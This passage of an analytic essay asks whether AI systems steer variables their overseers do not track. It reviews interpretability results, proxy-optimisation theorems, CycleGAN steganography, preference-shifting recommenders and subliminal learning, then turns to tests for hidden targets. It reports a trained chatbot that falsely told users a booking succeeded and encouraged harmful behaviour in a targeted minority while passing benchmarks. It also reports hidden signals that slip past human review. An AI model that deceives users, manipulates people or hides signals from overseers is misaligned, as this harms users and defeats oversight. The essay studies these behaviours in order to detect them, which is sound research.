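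However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match over many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still tended to rise with the size of the language model, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) adds a result that matters more for steering. It compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they were similar mainly in how they processed their inputs, and much less so in the computation that turned inputs into decisions. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. The paper concludes that shared architecture and data explain the remaining similarity. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues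 found to be inflated, so I put less weight on those two scores than on the finding that the models were less alike in how they reached decisions than in how they processed inputs. That finding fits Yudkowsky's guess that concepts about action would diverge more than concepts about the world.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity may partly reflect chance correlations, and that researchers should study how a model uses its representations in a task. The similarity scores are also limited as evidence about hidden targets because they are averages over many inputs. Two networks could agree about almost every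 picture while one of them tracked a quantity that the other did not.

### Mostly readable neurons

If AI systems share human variables, people should be able to recognise those variables inside a network. For years, single neurons seemed a bad place to look. In one well-known case, the same neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have fewer neurons than concepts to represent, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

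Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

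Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model was active for questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, password-cracking software and the Gospels. In both cases it was adding the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer.

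Researchers disagree about how far this goes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that a model needs only a small share of its neurons for any one word or word fragment. A critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), tested 23 open models and found that as models get larger, this share falls but the number of neurons needed rises. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone reading a larger model may therefore understand each neuron but still have many more to put together.

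In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons also detected harmful text, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. I think the neuron results are the best current evidence that language models mostly work with concepts people can describe. They do not show that the remaining neurons are unimportant, or that a target would have its own neuron.

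### From shared concepts to shared targets

A system that has all the usual concepts can still steer an unusual variable. As Carlsmith notes, an AI can know what people mean by honesty without being motivated by it. Its target could also be an odd combination of familiar variables. For example, a thousand on/off variables that everyone understands contain about 24 billion billion different groups of eight, and a system could pick any one group and keep the number of "on" variables in it even. An overseer who knew all thousand variables would still not know which group to check.

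Parity is also about as far from a natural latent as a variable can be. When the eight-switch machine starts its turn, any seven switches leave the parity of the full row completely undetermined, so parity fails the redundancy condition. After the machine acts, the left four switches always have the same parity as the right four, and the halves are otherwise unrelated. For someone who can see the whole row, the machine has therefore made this shared parity a natural latent, and by the theorem, any full account of how the halves are related must include it. Someone who can't see one of the switches can't detect the connection.

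Defenders of the fourth position can reasonably reply that a target that depends on every component is hard to steer as well as hard to see. If the machine misread each switch 1% of the time, it would judge the parity correctly 93% of the time with eight switches, but only 57% of the time with a hundred. The same error rate would barely affect an estimate of a coin's bias. Systems that work with noisy information should therefore tend to steer quantities they can estimate from many sources, which an overseer with incomplete records has the best chance of noticing. This makes targets like parity less likely in large, messy environments, but it protects overseers less when a system can read its variables exactly, as software often can.

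An overseer can miss even a familiar target if nobody records it. Wentworth's hypothesis is about which concepts people have or could learn, whereas an overseer's description depends on the available instruments and logs. People have understood even and odd numbers for thousands of years, but an observer whose camera misses one switch still sees what look like random coin tosses.

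## Have AI systems been observed steering untracked variables?

None of the cases usually cited clearly shows an AI system steering an untracked variable, in the sense of restoring it after a disturbance. In some, the system *exploited* such a variable, meaning its success depended on something outside its overseers' description. In others, it changed one as a side effect. The closest case is a simulated recommender system, where the researchers could see the behavior only because they had programmed the users.

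Published cases provide little evidence of how common hidden steering is. A case is discovered only when somebody measures the variable, so the published cases are those where researchers found a clue or set up the effect themselves. Most of the experiments did not disturb the variable and give the system a chance to respond, so researchers could not have distinguished steering from a side effect even when they measured the variable.

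### Attributes that a goal leaves out

Theory gives a reason to expect side effects on untracked variables. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the state of the world as a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A robot in this model maximises a *proxy*, a goal that depends on only some of the attributes.

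"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a robot's optimization of a proxy settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Until a missing attribute reaches its minimum, the robot can raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources for something the proxy counts.

Their example is a system that recommends content, whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

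Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy (revenue plus engagement), the total rises to its maximum of 20, with all four attributes at 5. The total is back to 16 by the time revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two fall to 1. Raising revenue and engagement further, from 7 to 7.07, reduces diversity and well-being to zero and the total to 14.1. An overseer who recorded only the proxy would have seen steady improvement, from 2 to 14.1.

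Under a second theorem, the loss can be as large as you like if some missing attribute can fall far enough and the problem meets a condition called *compactness*. Roughly, compactness means that, for any standard you set, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that standard.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a problem can meet it and still turn out well. In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally, and a robot maximises happiness alone until happiness reaches 4.25 and beauty reaches zero. People end up worse off if both started at 3, but slightly better off if both started at 2. The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under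 those measures too.

Neth's replacement condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some attribute missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting point. If both hold, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This condition is more plausible in the real world than the one it replaces, though nobody can check it without knowing how much the missing attribute matters. Neth accepts the first theorem but stresses that it describes only the long run, so it does not establish how soon the damage comes.

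In both versions the damage is a side effect, because the robot's goal doesn't refer to well-being. A disturbance could still make the damage look like a goal. If someone restored the diversity of the content at the expense of revenue, the robot would reduce it again, as it would if low diversity were its goal. An improvement that didn't reduce revenue would distinguish a side effect from a goal, because the robot would leave it alone, but the model contains no such improvements.

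Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the robot cannot cause this kind of harm if it holds every missing attribute constant. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The robot would have to steer untracked variables, and nobody could check that it was holding them at the right values. Neth considers the less demanding remedy of stopping optimization as soon as things seem to be getting worse overall. People could do this without measuring each attribute, but the effects may be delayed, and the decline may have an unrelated cause.

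### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to tell a low tone from a high one. Over thousands of generations, the algorithm tested each candidate design on the physical chip, kept the best ones, and varied them.

The final design worked without a clock, which engineers would normally use to keep time in such a circuit. Some of its cells had no path to the output in the wiring diagram, yet the circuit did worse when Thompson fixed those cells at a constant value. It also did worse on a different part of the same chip, or when the temperature was too far from the range in which it had evolved.

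Thompson's wiring diagram of the circuit left out physical properties of the silicon that the circuit depended on. He found this out by changing the circuit's location and temperature, which should have made no difference according to the diagram. The circuit did nothing to counteract either disturbance, so it exploited the physics of one piece of silicon without steering it.

### Photographs hidden in maps

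Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a similar effect in a neural network. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image, here aerial photographs and street maps, by training one network to turn photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. The maps must look real, and the second network must be able to recover the original photograph from the map.

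These two demands conflict, because a map leaves out most of what a photograph contains. Photographs with different roof colours or tree positions can correspond to the same map. Yet after training on about 1,000 images of each kind, the networks recovered photographs almost perfectly. The researchers noticed that a pattern of black dots on one white roof was missing from the map, which showed the roof as plain grey, but reappeared in the recovered photograph. When they increased the contrast in the apparently blank parts of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern.

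The researchers added noise to the maps to see how the pattern worked. Random variations of about three brightness levels out of 256, too small to see, changed the recovered photograph almost as much as any stronger noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG made the photograph unrecoverable. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine detail, not in the visible map.

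The pattern was untracked only for someone judging the maps by eye. The image file records every pixel, so anyone with the file who thought to look could compute the pattern. The noise test is also stronger evidence of where the information was than of whether anything was steering it, because the first network had finished before the noise was added and could not repair the signal.

Something like restoration is more likely to be found during training, because the two networks adjust to each other over many rounds. As training went on, Chu and colleagues needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to make the second network produce a photograph of their choice, so training was making that network more sensitive to faint signals. A later paper, *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019), proposes adding noise to each translated image during training, before the second network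 receives it. The noise is about as strong as the hidden signal, so it garbles the signal and the networks cannot rely on it. The defence works only if the networks then stop using the hidden signal. If training instead made the signal stronger until it got through the noise, that would be good evidence that the training process was steering it.

### Recommenders that move users' preferences

A recommender system can raise engagement by finding what people like, or by shifting their preferences towards things that are easier to supply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the second possibility with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulation represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and this direction gradually shifted towards whatever the user expected to find satisfying. Users whose preferences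 were in either of two regions of the circle chose more predictably, and a recommender could get more engagement from them.

The researchers compared a recommender trained only on immediate engagement with one trained on engagement over the whole interaction. Because they had written the simulation, they could read the users' preferences at every step. They scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

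| Chosen items scored by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, penalised for shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best in the first row, the only one that an ordinary engagement measure would cover. But it had moved its users' preferences into one small region of the circle, and the content they ended up with was worth nothing by their original preferences.

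The long-term recommender's influence on preferences was more than a side effect, for two reasons. First, the short-sighted recommender pushed preferences in the same direction but less strongly. Its influence was a side effect, because it was never rewarded for later engagement, and the long-term recommender's extra influence came from training that did reward later engagement. Second, users who received random recommendations drifted towards the opposite region, so the long-term recommender overcame a tendency the users already had, which is close to counteracting a disturbance.

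But nobody moved the users' preferences partway through to see whether the recommender would bring them back. All the users also started with similar preferences, so the experiment does not show that the recommender would have brought others to the same place. Giving half the users different starting preferences would be easy in a simulation like this and would do much to settle the question. Changing preferences was presumably a means to engagement, but that does not rule out steering.

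A real company cannot directly observe its users' preferences. To see how much it could infer, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' past choices and used it to estimate the scores. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but made the long-term recommender look less harmful than it was. When its items were scored by users' initial preferences, the estimated score was 1.28 and the true score was −0.08. The method also required an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and someone first had to decide that preferences were worth estimating.

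The researchers acknowledged that they chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they said in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. They showed that ordinary training for engagement can produce something like steering when users can be steered.

### Harm to a small minority of users

Language models can also learn to influence the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as smoking, gambling or violence. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The others preferred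 sound advice.

When only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from the background information it received. It encouraged them and behaved properly with everyone else. This happened even when the background did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. The researchers found the harm by scoring the model's conversations with the two groups separately, which they could do because they had created the groups. Mixing conventional safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total.

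A reviewer who read conversations at random could do better than the benchmarks. If the model misbehaves with all of the gameable users and nobody else, a sample of 100 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one in which it misbehaves. This assumes that the conversations come from the same kinds of users as in training and that the reviewer recognises the harm. Overt encouragement to take drugs is easy to spot, but Williams and colleagues found that language models acting as judges often failed to recognise subtler manipulation.

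In the clearest example, the chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

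This looks a little like restoration, because the researchers blocked one way of getting good ratings and the model learned another during training. But the developers were already recording the rating that recovered, and had chosen it as the goal. They were not tracking how the model got the ratings or from whom. The recovery also required a new round of training, so the experiment does not show that a finished model would work around an obstacle without further training.

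OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in the company's evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the checks that decided the release included no specific test for sycophancy. People noticed the flattery by reading the answers, so this variable was easy to understand once someone looked at it. The episode fits a side effect of training for approval at least as well as it fits steering.

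### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. They never gave the student the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than it had before this training.

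The untracked variable here is some statistical trace that the teacher's preference leaves in the numbers. An overseer who read the training data would see nothing about animals. As with the maps, the overseer has the data but would need some knowledge of the model to know what to compute from it.

Researchers later disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) linked it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular training shortcut. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. A number called the *rank* limits how complicated the additions can be. In Nief and Fu's experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the model's weights were trained.

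They also found that it depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The next table shows how often students of a teacher that preferred wolves, all at rank 8, mentioned wolves when asked about their favourite animal. The untrained model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
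|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In the bottom row, the student mentioned wolves very often with one opening sentence, and less often than an untrained model with another. This is a problem for anyone who tests models, because an evaluator who used only the second sentence could have concluded that nothing had been passed on to the student, even if they knew to ask about wolves.

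Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the effect does not depend on LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, which put the lowest ranks at a disadvantage. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks acquired the preference most strongly. With about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced a strong preference. Repeating a set of 10,000 sequences up to forty times was not an adequate substitute for more data.

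They hypothesise that a student can fit the numbers either by memorising them or by becoming slightly more like the teacher. Anything that favours simple solutions, including more data, makes the student more likely to become like the teacher. This would make the problem worse in practice, because using larger datasets and restricting how far a model can change are both ordinary choices that a developer might expect to be harmless. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same system prompt used in training, so their results do not weaken the finding that the prompt matters.

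Researchers noticed all of this because they had planted the preference and knew what to ask. Even then, asking directly did not always reveal it. Many of Feng's student models answered "Qwen", the name of the model, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a short story or a description of a perfect weekend. To find the preference, an overseer who did not suspect animals would have to compare the student with the original model across a very wide range of topics.

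Feng and colleagues also studied two variants. In one, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes any answer that hints at its preference. Later investigators found that subtle traces often remain, which people and language models can spot by reading the data. In the other, the researchers use an existing collection of paired answers instead of having the teacher write new ones. They keep the pairs in which a model told to love owls leans most strongly towards the preferred answer. Training on those pairs passes on the love of owls, which shows that selecting existing examples can be enough to transmit a preference.

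The teacher in these studies continues a list of numbers, and its preference affects the numbers as a side effect. Nothing in the studies suggests that it is trying to pass anything on. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) replaced the instruction with a fixed pattern added to the teacher's internal activity, and part of the same pattern then appeared inside the student. This looks more like copying an internal state than pursuing a goal, and nobody had asked the teacher to influence another model.

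Several experiments interfered with the effect. Earlier work found that it disappears if training skips the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief's team switched off the student's additional weights at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and most of the effect went away. Both interventions help locate the trace, but neither allowed a model to respond to the interference. A test for steering would have to change some of the teacher's numbers while it was still writing and check whether the later numbers made up for the lost signal.

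## Can tests from outside find a target nobody has named?

A test from outside changes something around a system and records how the system responds, without examining its internals. It can quickly check a suspected target, but finding a target to check is harder, because the number of variables a system could be steering grows much faster than the data. The difficulty depends largely on whether the tester can choose what to disturb or can only watch.

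### The test for the controlled variable

Psychologists have a procedure for checking a suspected target. It comes from *perceptual control theory*, which the control engineer William T. Powers began developing with colleagues in the 1950s. According to the theory, people and animals act to keep certain perceptions at values they set internally. A *controlled variable*, the theory's term for a target variable, is whatever a system keeps at such a value.

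Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, sets out the steps of the *test for the controlled variable*. The tester guesses a variable, applies a disturbance that ought to change it, and sees whether it changes. If it does, the system is not controlling it. If it hardly moves, the system may be controlling it, and the tester tries other disturbances until none of those that should affect the variable does so. In Marken's example, a beaver may be building its dam to silence the sound of running water. The tester plays the sound through a loudspeaker. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, the guess survives. (Marken adds that nobody has done this test systematically on dam building.)

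The tester needs to know what the disturbance would have done if nothing had opposed it. In the rubber-band game that Willett and colleagues used, if one end of the band is hooked over a peg and the tester pulls the other end away, the knot moves half as far as the tester's finger. Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, notes that the same pull barely moves the knot when a person is controlling it. If the knot moves the full predicted distance, nobody is controlling it. If it stays still, somebody probably is, but the tester still has to rule out simpler explanations. Runkel also describes a second check using a piece of cardboard, in which hiding the knot from the person ruins their control but hiding the tester's hand makes no difference. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to remove a variable from its inputs and see whether it can still restore that variable.

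A disturbance is necessary because a well-controlled variable is easy to miss in ordinary data. In one of Powers's experiments, people moved a handle to keep a cursor on a mark while an invisible disturbance pushed the cursor around. According to Marken, the handle movements had a correlation of about −0.99 with the disturbance and almost none with the cursor, the variable people were controlling. An analyst who searched an agent's logs for whatever correlated best with its actions could miss its target for the same reason.

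*A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) describes how Powers used the strong correlation. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor in one place or moving at a certain speed, and a computer inferred what they were controlling from how closely their actions opposed the disturbances it introduced. Mansell and Carey list three conditions for such experiments. The surroundings must contain things that matter to the participant's purposes, the tester must be able to apply or measure the disturbances, and the measuring must not itself disturb the participant. The first is difficult to meet when the purpose is unknown, and the third could fail with an AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

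### Distance or angle

Marken later applied a version of the test to a task whose goal seems obvious. Two participants used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down unpredictably on a screen. The cursor was to one side of the target, so the participants could have been controlling either the vertical distance between cursor and target, as most researchers would assume, or the angle of the line between them.

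Changing the sideways separation shows whether someone controls the vertical distance or the angle. A vertical error of 20 pixels is the same distance at any separation, but its angle shrinks from about 11° at a separation of 100 pixels to about 1° at 980. Someone who controls the angle should therefore track less accurately as the separation grows. Each participant did ten one-minute trials at five separations, from 0 to 980 pixels.

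Marken simulated one controller that kept the distance at zero and another that kept the angle at zero, and compared both with the participants. He could not just look for a disturbance that had no effect, because moving the mouse cannot cancel a change in separation. Both participants performed worse as the separation grew. The angle model accounted for an average of 99% of this variation in performance (R² = 0.99), compared with 51% for the distance model.

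The distance model could still explain why people did worse at wide separations if they see vertical distance less precisely when the two objects are far apart. Marken added a range of errors too small for the simulated controller to detect and fitted its width separately at different separations, which took four extra parameters. The angle model needed one, for a little random noise, because without it the model tracked better than the people did. Both models then matched the participants' overall performance, but the angle model reproduced the cursor's moment-to-moment path better for both participants. This is good evidence that these two people controlled the angle, although overall performance alone would not have settled the question. It also shows that a wrong candidate can remain plausible if the tester allows it enough adjustments.

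However, Marken had to think of the angle before he could test it. The experiment compared two hypotheses that he supplied, and if he had tested only distance, he might have accepted the adjusted distance model. *Just Following Instructions* describes a similar case. People were asked to control the size of a disk on a screen, and they appeared to do so until the experimenter varied the disks around it. The change showed that they were controlling the relationship between the disk and its surroundings. Nothing in the earlier data would have given the experimenter a reason to vary the other disks.

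Runkel's coin game lets people experience the same problem. One player lays out four coins according to a secret rule. The other moves the coins, and the first player corrects any move that breaks the rule. The second player may stop once confident of being able to make three moves that will be corrected and three that won't. Players are often sure that they have found a geometric pattern when the rule was to keep the coins in order of date or in alphabetical order (dime, nickel, penny, quarter). They make this mistake because their moves happened to affect the pattern and the order in the same way.

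Recognising the right answer is much easier than thinking of it. When Willett and colleagues told their viewers that the volunteer might be keeping the knot over the dot, 75% of the first group, none of whom had guessed it, rated the explanation highly believable. So did 68% of the online group. An overseer might similarly accept an AI system's real target at once if someone suggested it.

Even a successful test covers only what a system is controlling at the time. *Ensoul* (2023), which proposes a design for self-organising machines, holds that the procedure is the same for natural and artificial systems. But it notes that the test does not reveal everything a system can control, or what would make it switch from one variable to another, and suggests that researchers might develop separate tests for both. An agent that passed a test while writing code could therefore steer something else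 while handling email.

### A set that every path must cross

MacDermott and colleagues offer a partial way around the need to guess the target exactly. They prove a theorem about how MEG, their measure of goal-directedness, treats variables that lie between a system's decisions D and its real target T. Suppose that a set of variables S screens off D from T in the causal diagram, meaning that S blocks every path between them, including any path through a shared cause. Then

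MEG for T ≤ MEG for S.

An evaluator who measures S will therefore see at least as much goal-directedness as one who knows the target and measures it directly.

The theorem follows from replacing any utility function over the target with a function of S, which assigns to each value of S the expected utility given that value alone. If S blocks every path, each option the system could choose has the same expected utility under both functions. The two functions therefore predict the same behaviour, and a search over all functions of S will find the new one or a better one.

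The theorem implies that evaluators do not have to wait for distant effects. A system that steers something next week must do so through the state of the world tomorrow, so a complete enough record of tomorrow will show the steering. The theorem also suggests monitoring bottlenecks. If an agent runs on an isolated computer with a single network connection, everything it does to the outside world has to pass through that connection, whatever its target.

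Recording the bottleneck may not be enough, because other paths may bypass it. The scent-following mouse can reach the scent only by ending up on the correct side, so its final position is a bottleneck. But an evaluator who records only that position gets a score of 0. The scent is on the left half the time, so the mouse ends up there half the time, and no preference for one side predicts its moves better than chance. The scent's location affects both which way the mouse goes and whether that side is the scented one. If the evaluator also records the scent's location, a utility function that rewards being on the scented side predicts every move, and the score rises to 0.69, the maximum.

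MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that follow instructions. Such an agent may leave its surroundings in a different state each time because its instructions differ. An evaluator can fully measure its goal-directedness only by including the instruction among the target variables. An overseer of a software agent would therefore want to record everything the agent reads as well as everything it sends, and would not have to know in advance which input mattered. This is often practical because both may pass through the same interface.

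The drawback, as with recording everything, is that nearly every system looks goal-directed. The next table gives the scores of four mice on three sets of variables, assuming the evaluator also lists the scent as an input to the mice's decisions.

| Mouse | Final position | Position and scent's location | Whether it reached the scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the scent | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Avoids the scent | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
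| Always turns left | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle set catches every mouse that behaves predictably, including the one with the jammed wheel. The last column separates the mice that respond to the scent from those that do not, but the evaluator has to know about the scent to use it. Sets of variables close to a system's actions miss so little that an evaluator can learn very little from a high score on them. Sets further away are more informative, but they may miss a path to the target.

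To calculate MEG, an evaluator must also be able to run various policies in the system's environment and measure the results. Logs of one agent's behavior are not enough, so the method suits a simulator better than an agent already working for customers.

### Counting the candidates

Marken points out in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that a controlled variable in the physical world is typically a function of many variables. Romeo's distance from Juliet, for instance, depends on where both of them are. A tester who has recorded all the relevant quantities therefore still has to find which function of them the system controls.

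The eight-switch machine, which keeps the number of "on" switches even, is small enough for an exact count. Suppose a tester can see all eight switches and suspects that the machine keeps the parity of some group of them constant, but doesn't know which group. There are 255 groups to check. In the snapshots, the parity of any wrong group behaves like a fair coin, so the chance that it stays the same through 20 snapshots is 2 × (1/2)²⁰. The expected number of wrong groups that survive is

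254 × 2 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.0005.

Twenty snapshots are therefore almost certain to leave only the right answer.

The search fails if the tester doesn't know to look for parity. A yes/no variable can be any rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the row's 256 settings, and there are 2²⁵⁶ such rules, or about 10⁷⁷. Suppose the tester watches until every even setting has appeared, which takes about 700 snapshots on average. A rule is still a candidate if it gives the same answer, yes or no, for all 128 even settings. It can give any answers for the 128 odd settings, because they never appear. This leaves 2 × 2¹²⁸ = 2¹²⁹ rules, or about 7 × 10³⁸, and more snapshots would not eliminate any of them.

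A tester can eliminate candidates by putting the row into an odd setting and watching the machine change it. If the machine acts only when its target variable has the wrong value, this rules out every candidate that has the same value in that setting as in the even ones. Each odd setting tested halves the number of candidates. Testing all 128 leaves two, which are the same variable with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

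So 128 disturbances can find the target, which no number of snapshots could, and the tester doesn't need to think of parity beforehand. But the number of settings doubles with every added switch. With 40 switches, testers would have to try about 550 billion odd settings. For anything much larger than the original machine, they have to assume something about the form of the target, such as that it is a parity, changes smoothly, or can be described by a short formula.

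### Finding a parity in noisy data

Even when testers assume the right form, the search can take too long. A thousand switches form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, far too many to check one at a time. If the machine never makes a mistake, testers can solve for the group instead, because each snapshot gives an equation about which switches belong to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds a hidden parity quickly when the data contain no errors.

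If the machine sometimes fails, some of the equations are false and the tester cannot tell which. The simplest remedy is to pick about a thousand snapshots at random, solve the equations, check the answer against the remaining snapshots, and start again if it is wrong. An attempt succeeds only if none of the chosen snapshots contains a failure. If the machine fails in 0.1% of rounds, this takes about three attempts on average. At 1% it takes about 23,000, and at 10% about 6 × 10⁴⁵.

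Computer scientists know this problem as *learning parity with noise*. In its usual form, the solver receives rows of random bits. Each row has a label that gives the parity of a secret group of its bits, but some of the labels are wrong. If you treat the label as one more switch, each example becomes a snapshot of a row in which a secret group usually has an even number of switches on. A fast general method for finding what such a machine steers would therefore also solve learning parity with noise, which is thought to be hard enough that cryptographers base encryption schemes on it.

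Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, review the best known methods for finding a hidden parity in noisy data. One family takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, multiplied by the noise rate. Others take time that grows slightly more slowly than exponentially in n, with an exponent proportional to n/log n given an enormous number of examples and to n/log log n given a more modest number. They also note that detecting whether the data contain a hidden parity is as hard as finding it. An overseer would therefore gain little by settling for knowing that *something* was being steered.

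An overseer might most want a certificate that the AI is not steering any parity of the recorded variables. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives the first subexponential-time algorithm that can certify something similar, that no solution satisfies much more than half of the equations in a random system of parity equations. Even so, subexponential time can be far too long for a thousand variables.

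Smaller groups are easier to find. According to *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)*, earlier methods could take fewer steps than checking every group of a given size, but still needed at least as many steps as there are groups of half that size. With a thousand switches, that means at least 41 billion steps for a hidden group of eight, which a computer can handle, and at least about 3 × 10²³ for a hidden group of twenty. Noisy parities are therefore a serious obstacle mainly for targets that depend on many variables at once, which are also the hardest to steer.

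### Choosing what to disturb

A tester who can flip the switches, rather than only receive snapshots, avoids these difficulties and can find a steered parity easily, even with noise. The tester starts each trial from a setting that the machine leaves alone, flips one switch, and sees whether the machine reacts. It should react only if that switch belongs to the group. Suppose the reaction is misleading in 10% of trials. If the tester tries each switch 15 times and goes by the majority, there is about a 97% chance that all thousand answers will be right. That takes 15,000 trials, compared with the 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts that the simplest method needs with snapshots.

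The tester's choice of disturbances matters. If the tester flipped a random set of k switches each time instead of one, the results would form a problem called noisy k-XOR. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, explains that with n switches, about 2n trials (2,000 for a thousand switches) contain enough information to tell whether there is a hidden group. But when k is three or more, known fast methods can need far more trials. One of them compares the results when the same set comes up twice, which takes on the order of n^(k/2) trials, or a million for a thousand switches flipped four at a time. Other fast methods need fewer trials if there is little noise, and nobody knows how close a fast method can get to 2n.

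Disturbances also help when a variable is missing from the record. Suppose the tester can see and flip only seven of the eight switches. The tester stops the coin tosses, so that the row stays as the machine left it, and flips one visible switch. The number of switches that are on is now odd, so the machine flips a random switch, and the tester sees that switch move seven times out of eight. If the tester flips two visible switches, the machine does nothing, but if the tester flips three, it acts again. After some repetition, the tester can conclude that the machine acts only after an odd number of flips. This reveals nearly everything about the machine's target, even though the tester cannot see the eighth switch and snapshots of the machine look like coin tosses.

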